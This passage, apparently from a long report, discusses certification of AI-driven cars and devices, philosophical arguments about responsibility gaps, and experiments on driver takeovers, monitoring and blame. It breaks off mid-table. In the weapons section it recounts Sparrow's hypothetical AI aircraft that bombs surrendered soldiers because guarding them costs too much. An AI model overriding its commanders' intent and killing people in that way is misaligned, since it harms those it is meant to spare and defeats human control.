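A plan like this is only as good as its tests. Suppose the filter must process 300 recordings of dangerous pauses in the heartbeat without discarding any. By the rule of three, a pass supports the claim that it discards fewer than 1% of them. A version that really discards 1.5% has only about a 1% chance of passing. But if the maker tries 20 such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

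$$1-(1-0.985^{300})^{20}\approx 0.19$$

or 19%. The protocol should therefore keep the test recordings away from the developers and limit how often they can reuse them.

### Cars in the United States: certify first, investigate later

Carmakers in the United States don't need federal approval before selling a car. They certify themselves that it meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks only afterwards, through tests, investigations and recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but none tests whether a driverless car can drive. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) reports on how 81 of the standards apply to unconventional designs, including driverless cars.

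The US government has begun work on rules for how driverless cars drive, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported in July 2026. An entry in the federal regulatory agenda shows that NHTSA plans to ask for comments on how to assess these cars and expects eventually to use objective, repeatable tests of their driving skills. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, will accept comments until at least the end of July 2027 on topics that include safety cases, remote assistance and road works.

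States decide who may use their roads. California requires permits for testing driverless cars and for offering them to the public, and relies heavily on companies' reports of their own testing. Many other states require less. A permit is most useful when something goes wrong, because the state can quickly withdraw or narrow it. California did this to Cruise in 2023 and to Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026.

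### Cars in Europe and under the UN rules: approval before sale

European countries require approval before a vehicle type goes on sale. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require tests, and documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system poses no unreasonable risk over its lifetime. A national authority checks the evidence, often with the help of a testing company. The EU also capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law. This limited the number of cars exposed to an undiscovered fault. In March 2026 the EU lifted the cap for cars that park themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Parking at low speed involves a much narrower range of conditions than driving in a city.

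A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains why there are two versions. One, now called Regulation No. 185, binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they recognise each other's approvals. The other is a template for a group that includes the United States and China. A country that decides it can't adopt the template need only explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China has its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

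Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will fail only if more than a fifth of them object.

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must show through a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists other requirements, including an audited safety management system, evidence that the manufacturer's simulators are credible, a data recorder in each vehicle, and monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the forum the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

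This leaves assessors with a lot to decide. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a UK proposal that each manufacturer explain what it means by a competent and careful driver. The UK accepted that there could be several approaches, so two companies could meet the same rule by comparing their cars with different kinds of driver. Japan has also asked whether the rules need special provisions for end-to-end models, because it can be hard to reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, described the rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

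| | Main evidence | Who checks it | When the software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Europe | Learning assurance: data, training records, independent tests | EASA | A new version needs fresh assurance; new onboard hardware needs an impact analysis |
| Aviation, US | Evidence agreed for each project | FAA staff, and company employees to whom the FAA delegates work | A new version needs fresh assurance |
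| Medicine, US | Equivalence to an existing device, or clinical data for high-risk devices | FDA staff | New submission for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them |
| Cars, US | The maker's own certificate; a permit in some states | NHTSA, mostly after sale; state agencies | The company installs updates without federal approval and must recall defects |
| Cars, Europe and UN rules | Safety case, audited management system, tests | National approval authority | The maker validates the new version; changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |

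The last column involves a trade-off. Waymo needed no federal approval for the software release that made its cars drive past school buses. An authority that reviewed every release might have caught the fault, but only if its staff had thought to test how a car waits for a bus. The review could also have delayed the repair, which Waymo began installing within a week of approving it.

The Netherlands suggested a compromise in October 2026. Regulators would audit how a company manages its AI, from collecting data to controlling changes, and would not have to approve each updated model again. This resembles the FDA's plans, but the FDA agrees in advance on particular changes and the tests they must pass. An audit protects people less unless it also includes such tests.

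### Can a safety case justify a decision already taken?

The company that wants approval also writes the safety case, often after spending years on the product. Its engineers may look for evidence that the system is safe and neglect reasons to think it isn't. This happened with the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage this kind of confirmation bias and that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

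Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least exposes its assumptions to critics. Other methods don't remove the bias. Boeing's assessment of MCAS relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots, and a fixed driving test would tempt developers to train their models to pass it. The defenders' reply is convincing only if the critics are independent and have enough time, skill and access to the data. EASA includes an authority's expertise and access among the matters to settle before approval. The FDA's loss of AI scientists shows that a regulator can't take that expertise for granted.

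A safety case is also harder to adjust after the fact if the company must set the pass marks before testing and say in advance which results in service would prove the case wrong. For example, a robotaxi company could commit to suspending service near schools after a stated number of school-bus violations. Regulators would like earlier warnings of crashes. Researchers tested simple danger signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, in work that the European Commission presented in October 2026 and GlobalAutoRegs summarised. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash about 88% of the time. But this measure would miss a car that drove steadily past a stopped school bus with plenty of space ahead.

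## The argument that no one is responsible for what a learning machine does

A learning machine can pass every review and still kill someone, and some philosophers have argued that there may then be no one to hold responsible. They call this a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for a harm but no person had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. Matthias (2004) gave the argument its standard form in *The responsibility gap*.

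### The argument in seven steps

Matthias starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility between makers and users. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down her house, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control, which includes being able to act differently.
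2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator. She knows from it how the machine will behave, so she answers for what it does when it works as described. The maker answers when it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour after it leaves the maker. No manual can describe that behaviour in advance, so neither the maker nor the operator has enough knowledge or control.
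4. Often nobody else can supervise the machine, because it acts too fast, has better information than any person, or works where no expert is available.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it does.
6. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
7. Morality and law must therefore find a way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

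Matthias first imagines a rover on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss. Matthias then imagines a rover that steers itself. After each stretch of ground, it stores a picture and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If this rover falls into a hole, the technician did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly coded, and that the rover relied on pictures it collected after landing.

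Another example is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker may be able to prove that the average waiting time will approach the shortest possible, but could not have predicted this wait.

### Control can come before the harm

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, challenges the premise about control with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car at that moment, but she knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive, which is enough to make her responsible. The control that matters may therefore lie in an earlier decision, such as the decision to sell a machine or put it on the road.

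Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls that a different point. For cars and implants it is close to the main point, because it identifies people who could have chosen differently.

The premise about the manual fits some of these devices badly. Waymo both develops its driving software and runs the taxi service, so control never passes to a separate operator, and the passenger chooses little more than a destination. A clinician can use a pacemaker's manual to control its settings, but the patient has almost no control over them. Manuals for ordinary machines also leave things out. Airbus had not taught pilots everything about the A320's stall protection. When an operator lacks knowledge that the maker could have supplied, people can blame the maker for the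 omission, so there is no gap in responsibility.

### What freezing the model changes

Matthias gives several reasons why makers lose control, and only some of them apply to a frozen model:

| Reason for the loss of control | Does it apply to a frozen model? |
|---|---|
| The machine changes after release | No: the version in use is the version the maker tested |
| Learning by trial and error makes mistakes unavoidable | Not in service: the trial and error happens before release, mostly in simulators |
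| Users and surroundings shape its behaviour | Only through the next release, which the company can review first |
| Nobody can read what a neural network has learned | Yes |
| The machine acts where its maker can't see it | Partly: robotaxis send back records, but a clinician may see an implant's data days later |

The fourth reason is serious, because good test scores do not reveal everything a network will do, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers showed. But a frozen release has a date, a test record and people who approved it. If those people knew that the tests left gaps, that knowledge is relevant to whether they should have approved the release.

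Freezing also undermines the claim that society can't do without machines that learn during operation. Matthias correctly expected that jobs like driving in traffic would need learned software. But he was wrong, at least so far, that practically useful technologies would have to keep learning while in use, since Waymo's robotaxis appear to manage with frozen releases.

Matthias's argument would apply with more force to an insulin pump whose network kept retraining on one patient's readings, because the maker could never test the version each patient ended up with. The maker could still cap the dose with a simple, fixed backup program, so it is sometimes possible to control a machine without being able to predict what it will do. The cap would not help a patient harmed by a dose below it, and his argument still partly applies to that case.

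### Foreseeing the kind of accident

The handbook chapter argues that a person can be responsible for an accident without knowing when or where it will happen, as long as she could foresee that kind of accident. Anyone who uses a self-driving car, for example, knows or ought to know that it might hit a cyclist or run into a group of people.

This is persuasive only if the kind of harm is defined neither too broadly nor too narrowly. "Someone may get hurt" is true of every car and gives a designer nothing to act on, while no one could predict the exact time and place of a crash. A fair test is whether the forecast was specific enough for someone to take a precaution. Uber can be faulted under this test because it trained its safety operators to expect the kind of pedestrian that its software handled badly.

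Waymo's school-bus fault is a harder case, because perhaps nobody could reasonably have expected the new release to make cars drive around stopped buses. But any responsibility gap closed once the company's engineers identified the fault. From then on, Waymo was deciding how long to run a known risk, and whether to run it near Austin's schools. Such gaps tend to be temporary, because the company learns from the first accident what to look for.

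Matthias anticipates the reply that makers at least know how often their machines fail. He imagines a finding that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, and objects that such a figure doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. He is right about single accidents. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but an injured cyclist can't learn from that rate whether somebody made a mistake in her case.

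At the same rate, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would be in about 135 injury crashes. When the company decides to run the fleet, it can't know who will be hurt, or how many of the crashes will be its cars' fault, but it can be practically certain that there will be some. It is knowingly imposing a risk and has to justify doing so. If it took reasonable care, and if its cars are safer than the drivers they replace, it may have a good justification. Even then, it has to answer to the people who are injured, though it may not deserve their blame.

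### Weapons and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes an argument like Matthias's about weapons controlled by artificial intelligence, but concludes that armies should not use them. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has made no error; it may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argues that it is unsatisfactory to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. Yet he holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because the dead deserve that much respect and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

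The argument depends largely on how independent the machine is. Sparrow holds that an agent is autonomous when its actions come from its own ends, and that no one else can then be responsible for what it does. A pacemaker or a robotaxi has no ends of its own in this sense. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also offers a counterexample in which the agent does have ends. An officer arms a child soldier, who kills civilians. Few people would blame the child, but most would blame the officer, who set something dangerous in motion knowing that he could not control it.

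Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible for every death also seems too strong for roads and hospitals. When a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and kills a pedestrian, people accept that nobody is to blame, and they don't conclude that driving is wrong. His point about relatives applies better to these settings, because a family whose child is killed by a driverless car is surely owed an explanation, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

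*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that when people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. But robots lack the moral capacities that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers usually won't deserve it either, because on the standard view they must have intended the harm, been reckless about it, or been grossly negligent. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

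Danaher separates this from a gap in compensation, which he thinks lawmakers can fill with insurance funds or strict liability (a duty to pay without proof of fault). If a robotaxi kills a cyclist because of an obscure software fault, her family may still feel that no justice has been done, even if an insurer pays them in full. Danaher mainly predicts this mismatch and does not object to robots as such.

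His weakest premise is that makers won't deserve punishment, since that depends on what they did. A manager who knows that a car fails to brake for pedestrians and releases it anyway is reckless in the ordinary sense, however complex the network is. A more worrying possibility is that people who want a culprit will blame whoever was nearest. Arizona prosecuted the safety operator in Tempe, and the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system in this way a "moral crumple zone".

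### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility, legal responsibility and liability together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this hides several problems with different causes. They distinguish four gaps, here with examples involving cars and implants:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
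| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Two teams make reasonable changes to a car's software; the changes interact, and the car hits a child |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her own decisions to those they affect | A cardiologist can't tell a patient why a learned filter discarded the recording of a dangerous pause |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions to the public | A state can't explain why it let a robotaxi fleet keep driving, because the company holds the video and the logs |
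| Active responsibility | People who see that they have a duty to prevent harm, and who are able and willing to carry it out | A manager halves the number of people watching the test cars and thinks of it only as a saving |

A remedy for one of these gaps may do nothing for another. Software that displays the reasons for its output would help the cardiologist, but being able to explain a failure afterwards doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted it. A compensation fund would pay the child's family but wouldn't change the manager's habits, especially if the company can easily afford the payments.

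Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that such gaps can arise without any learning. The Boeing 737 MAX fits their description, since MCAS followed a fixed rule and the Lion Air crash still had many contributing causes. This counts against Matthias's claim that learning machines create the problem, though learning can make it worse.

Their fourth category, a gap in active responsibility, uses the word "gap" loosely. Such a gap may help to cause an accident, but there is often someone to blame for it afterwards. If a manager ignored a duty to prevent harm, for example, the manager is to blame.

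### Is the gap a problem?

Several philosophers deny that machines create a special gap in responsibility. Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible covers a range of practices, and that some of them work on machines. People can impose sanctions on an AI system, correct its behaviour and see that it does better, much as they do with each other. One objection is that retraining a network corrects it without holding it to account. A network can't regret an injury or apologise for it, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that it makes no sense to hold something responsible if others' reactions can't affect it.

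Peter Königs asks what would be so bad about a responsibility gap if there were one. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) places him among the "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. A hypothetical example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose that human drivers injure 1,000 people and are to blame for 700 of the injuries. If driverless cars would injure only 180 people, with nobody to blame, the share of injuries without a culprit rises from 30% to 100%. But the number of such injuries falls from 300 to 180, and 820 fewer people are hurt.

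The handbook chapter adds that blame serves two purposes, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's worth, and that other means can serve both. An engineer can repair the software, and a funeral can honour the dead. But engineers repair software because somebody expects it of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people who expect to escape blame have less reason to take care, in which case the number of injuries might rise above 180. A funeral also doesn't answer Sparrow's question, because the relatives still don't know who decided what, and why.

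Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offer a more careful version of the argument. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. It could accept failures of intelligent machines on the same terms, provided that their makers reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person, and keep failures as rare as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this nearly assumes what it needs to prove. Engineers have long-established standards of care for bridges, but nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a trained network. If engineers decide what is feasible, they may also sincerely conclude that none of them is ever to blame. This is a strong objection to letting engineers set the standard, but it doesn't show that a fair standard is impossible. Regulators are now trying to set one by writing safety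 cases and test requirements.

### Answering for a known risk

The example of the driver with epilepsy suggests a more direct reply, that anyone who knowingly takes a risk is responsible for the result. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* applies this first to users, such as the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the owner who rides in a self-driving car. But a robotaxi's passenger is surely the wrong person to hold responsible, because they know no more about its software than a bus passenger knows about the brakes. Responsibility more plausibly falls on the company, which has the test results and crash records and decides when and where the cars run.

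A further difficulty is that almost everything people do imposes some risk. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy because the risk she imposes is unreasonably high and she could have taken a taxi. A taxi safer than the average driver would also have imposed a risk on cyclists, though a smaller one, and nobody would blame her for taking it. Knowledge of a risk therefore shows who has to justify it, but whether they deserve blame depends on how large the risk was, what the alternatives were and what precautions they took. The chapter also accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

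Matthias's example of a program that detects lung cancer illustrates how this might work. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias says that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand, because society has decided to use a risky technology for its overall benefits. But in that case people knew of the risk and accepted it, so there are still people who can be asked to explain their decision.

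### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Trystan Goetze and Maximilian Kiener argue that someone can be answerable for the harm even if nobody is at fault. Goetze argues that designers are "morally entangled" with what their systems do, somewhat as parents are with what their children do. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but still ought to apologise and put it right. Kiener argues that a person can choose to become answerable, much as she can create an obligation by making a promise. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, had earlier proposed that a person accept a prestigious office and in return answer for whatever the machines do.

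These proposals suit the duty to explain and apologise. They work less well for blame, because agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person deserve it. On Danaher's account, punishing a blameless volunteer would leave the retribution gap open and add an injustice. A company could also create a scapegoat by giving the title to someone with no power to change the software.

Relying on volunteers also has a weakness. Cruise's staff did not even mention the dragging when they met regulators. A state could avoid this by making the commitment a condition of the permit. Before a car carried its first passenger, the company would have to name a senior person who had the authority to stop the fleet and would explain any serious accident in public.

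A more radical idea is to give duties to the machine itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares this with maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused when its owner is out of reach. The court doesn't have to believe that the ship is conscious. The comparison is meant for AI agents that keep running after their owners die, so it fits a robotaxi poorly, because a robotaxi's owner is easy to find. An implant whose maker has gone bankrupt is a closer match, but a court could not seize and sell a patient's pacemaker, so the patient would need an insurance fund. Either arrangement would provide compensation without establishing who was at fault.

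### Meaningful human control

Instead of looking for someone to blame after an accident, designers could try to make sure beforehand that there will be someone. This is the aim of "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. In the version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, it has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its people and organisations, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it.
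- **Tracing:** for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can and can't do, knows that she may have to answer for it, and is able to live up to that role.

Neither condition requires anyone to hold a steering wheel. A driverless car on a reserved lane with clear signs might meet both, and putting a person in the driver's seat doesn't guarantee that a car meets either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the idea to the Tempe crash. Prosecutors concentrated on the operator because she could have braked. But the car was on that road because Uber wanted to develop unfinished technology there and Arizona wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that Uber and the state also bear some moral blame, at least at first sight, and owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

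The tracing condition is useful because an assessor could notice that a system fails it before the system goes into service. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a case in which managers and designers have the technical ability to prevent accidents but lack the motivation, while drivers have the motivation but lack the skill. Nobody in that case meets all the requirements for fair blame.

Tracking is vaguer, because the relevant people often have conflicting reasons. Drivers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi want it to clear the road, and parents want it to wait for the school bus. Waymo's cars responded to the first reason when they should have responded to the second. This counts as a failure of tracking only if the parents' reason takes priority, and that priority comes from traffic law or ethics rather than from the idea of control.

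Meaningful human control also doesn't close the responsibility gap for the machine Matthias described. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge in a footnote that it may be incompatible with systems that can reprogram themselves. In practice, following the approach means doing without such machines unless someone can keep them within limits, an option Matthias thought unrealistic. Regulators have so far mostly chosen this option for cars and aircraft.

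### Many people responsible, or none

When many people contribute to a harm, it can seem that no one is responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had not checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that would have warned the captain. Several people were responsible, but it was difficult to work out how responsible each of them was. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

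The Tempe crash was a case of many hands, meaning that many people contributed to it, including the operator, the engineers and the managers. Investigators with good records can work out who was responsible for what in such a case. If nobody is responsible for a harm, more investigation won't help, and society can only compensate the victim and try to prevent it from happening again.

When many people contribute to a system, no individual may be to blame for its failure if each person's contribution was reasonable, as may have been true of Waymo's school-bus fault. The company can still be at fault for having no process to catch problems caused by the way those contributions interact. Some philosophers doubt that blaming a company means much, since it has no feelings. But a company can lose its permit, as Cruise did, and its managers will care about that loss.

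Researchers have begun to measure joint causes in traffic. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, count how many moves a road user could make without a collision. They then ask how many more there would have been if a group $G$ of other road users had acted as expected. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the group's causal responsibility for what happens to road user $j$ is

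$$\frac{n_j(G\text{ acts as expected})-n_j(G\text{ acts as it did})}{n_j(G\text{ acts as expected})}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of collision-free moves open to $j$. Suppose a cyclist would have five safe moves if two cars both stayed where they were, but has only three because both pull out and block the same two moves. If either car alone had stayed put, the other would still have blocked them. Each car's individual score is therefore $(3-3)/3=0$, although the cyclist is plainly boxed in. Taken together, the cars score $(5-3)/5=0.4$. In a simulation of a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians, the individual measure detected the robot's influence on only three of them, while the group measure detected it on all seven.

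This removes one illusory gap in responsibility, in which everyone can truthfully say that the result would have been the same without them. The researchers don't claim to measure blame, and their simulations use a simple grid in which the expected action is always to stand still. On a real road, what people expect depends on who has right of way, so the measure needs a legal or moral standard to produce a number. It also covers only those present in the traffic, so in the Tempe case it would include the car and the pedestrian but not the managers at Uber.

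Tibebu and Shemtaga claim a much more general result about people and AI agents that influence each other in a loop. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility. Only those who helped cause an outcome may have a share, no one's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee that type of outcome, at least one share must be substantial, and the shares must add up to 1. They prove, under some assumptions about how the agents behave, that no division can meet all four conditions once the machines are autonomous enough.

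The core of the proof is short. If $\Lambda$ measures the autonomy of the least autonomous machine in a loop of $n$ members, each member can foresee certain outcomes with probability at most $1-\Lambda$. Their shares then add up to at most $n(1-\Lambda)$, which is less than 1 whenever

$$\Lambda>1-\frac{1}{n}$$

A robotaxi and the remote assistant who answers its questions form a loop of two, so the autonomy threshold is 0.5. If the car's autonomy were 0.6, each could have at most 0.4 of the responsibility, and at least a fifth would belong to nobody.

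The theorem depends on its conditions, and the one about foresight is hard to accept. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. Read literally, the condition limits the driver's share of responsibility to 0.0001 and leaves nearly all the rest with nobody, even though no learning machine was involved. People blame drunk drivers for taking a risk they had no right to take, however unlikely a death was, and they can judge a company that releases a self-driving car in the same way.

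## Experiments on human supervisors and on how people assign blame

Makers of driver-assistance systems say the driver must watch the road at all times and is therefore fully responsible when the automation fails. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) disputes this, partly because the same companies use marketing to win drivers' trust in the automation. Whether it is fair to blame a supervisor depends partly on what a person can do in the seconds available, which experiments can measure.

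### Taking over from the car

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance on real roads. They set aside planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, and studied 6,206 of the rest. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. For each case they calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed.

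In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 3 seconds. If it keeps closing at that speed for 1.2 seconds, the gap shrinks to 18 metres and the time to collision to 1.8 seconds.

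These figures don't show that the drivers made things worse. A driver who brakes because a gap is closing will see it close further until the brakes take effect, and the automation might have done no better. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off, so many of these drivers were paying attention. But the data cover only takeovers, so they leave out drivers who never reacted.

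*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which participants did a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. The car asked them to take over when it was seven seconds, or about 194 metres, from a collision. Each participant did nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. People who expect a request within a minute are probably more alert than a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour.

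Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) in which drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 100 km/h, a car covers 53 metres in the shorter time and 714 metres in the longer. The slowest drivers would presumably have hurried if they had seen a hazard, but a designer who sets the warning time by the average driver will still leave the slower ones too little time.

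*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that drivers who respond faster may brake abruptly, swerve or leave smaller safety margins, because they touch the controls before they understand the situation.

Pilots have a similar difficulty. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots still handled the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The sample is small, but the Boeing 737 MAX crews also had trouble mainly with working out what was wrong.

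### How attention fades, and whether monitoring helps

Long periods of automated driving with little to do make people sleepy, so the experimenters in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* had their participants sit through 20 minutes of monotonous driving. Psychologists have known about the problem since 1948, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps and found that they detected 10% to 15% fewer after half an hour.

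Crash reports from China fit this pattern. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers news reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distraction contributed to 28.7% of crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% of other crashes. But speeding was also more common in the automated group (24.0% against 13.1%), and automation doesn't obviously make people speed, so the two groups of drivers may differ in other ways. Journalists may also look harder for a distracted driver when the car was steering itself.

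Many cars now monitor the driver with a camera or a sensor in the steering wheel, and sound a warning if the driver seems inattentive. Streetsblog's *How Automakers Can Stop Humans From Over Relying on Automated Safety Tech* (2022) described the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's (IIHS) criteria for such safeguards and reported that no system fully met them at the time. When IIHS rated 14 systems in 2024, it judged 11 poor and only one acceptable. The ratings measure whether a car has the recommended safeguards, but not whether those safeguards prevent crashes.

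In a test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo (2018), drivers supervised a very reliable automated car for about 30 minutes before the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

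Drivers who weren't looking would surely have done worse, so monitoring is still worthwhile. But a camera can check only where a driver is looking. A driver who watches the road for half an hour and sees the car handle everything correctly has good reason to expect it to handle the next situation too.

### Remote assistants

Experiments on drivers who take over from a car's software are weak evidence of how well remote assistants perform. The driver has been sitting in the car, whereas the assistant joins a scene already under way, with camera images and a question from the software. The companies have disclosed little about how well their assistants perform.

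Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* summarises the answers. All seven, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to say how often the assistants step in. Only Waymo used assistants overseas, and a substantial share of its assistants had no US driver's licence. The delay between car and assistant varied widely, and each company decided for itself how much delay was unsafe. At 30 mph, a quarter-second delay puts the car more than three metres beyond where the assistant sees it, though this matters less if the car is waiting for the assistant's answer.

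Waiting for confirmation also causes problems. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo said its cars had asked for confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that the requests piled up. An assistant may therefore be under the most pressure to answer quickly when a problem affects a whole city.

The missing frequencies matter because even careful people make mistakes. Suppose a fleet of 4,000 cars sends five questions per car each day, and assistants answer 99.9% of them correctly. They would still give 20 wrong answers a day. Most would probably do no harm, but one might be like the "No" that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. The question rate and the accuracy rate are invented, because the companies haven't published the real ones.

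### The moral crumple zone

The crumple zone of a car is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person who takes the blame for an automated system similarly protects the reputation of the system and its makers. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises her account, in which that person receives more blame than their limited control warrants.

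Elish developed the idea from case studies, including the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of the Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. She compared what the operators could see and do with how official and public accounts described their mistakes. Such cases can show how an operator comes to be blamed, and the prosecution of Uber's safety operator fits the pattern. But Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens. It didn't happen in the Cruise case, where nobody was in the driver's seat and the company lost its permits. To find out whether people tend to blame the nearest human, researchers have to vary who is in the car and keep the crash the same.

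### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and their co-authors (2020) ran five studies asking people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame or had caused the death.

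If the main driver was on a safe course and the second steered into the pedestrian, participants blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. The results changed when both made a mistake, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing. Participants then blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame for the human, in points |
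|---|---|---|---|
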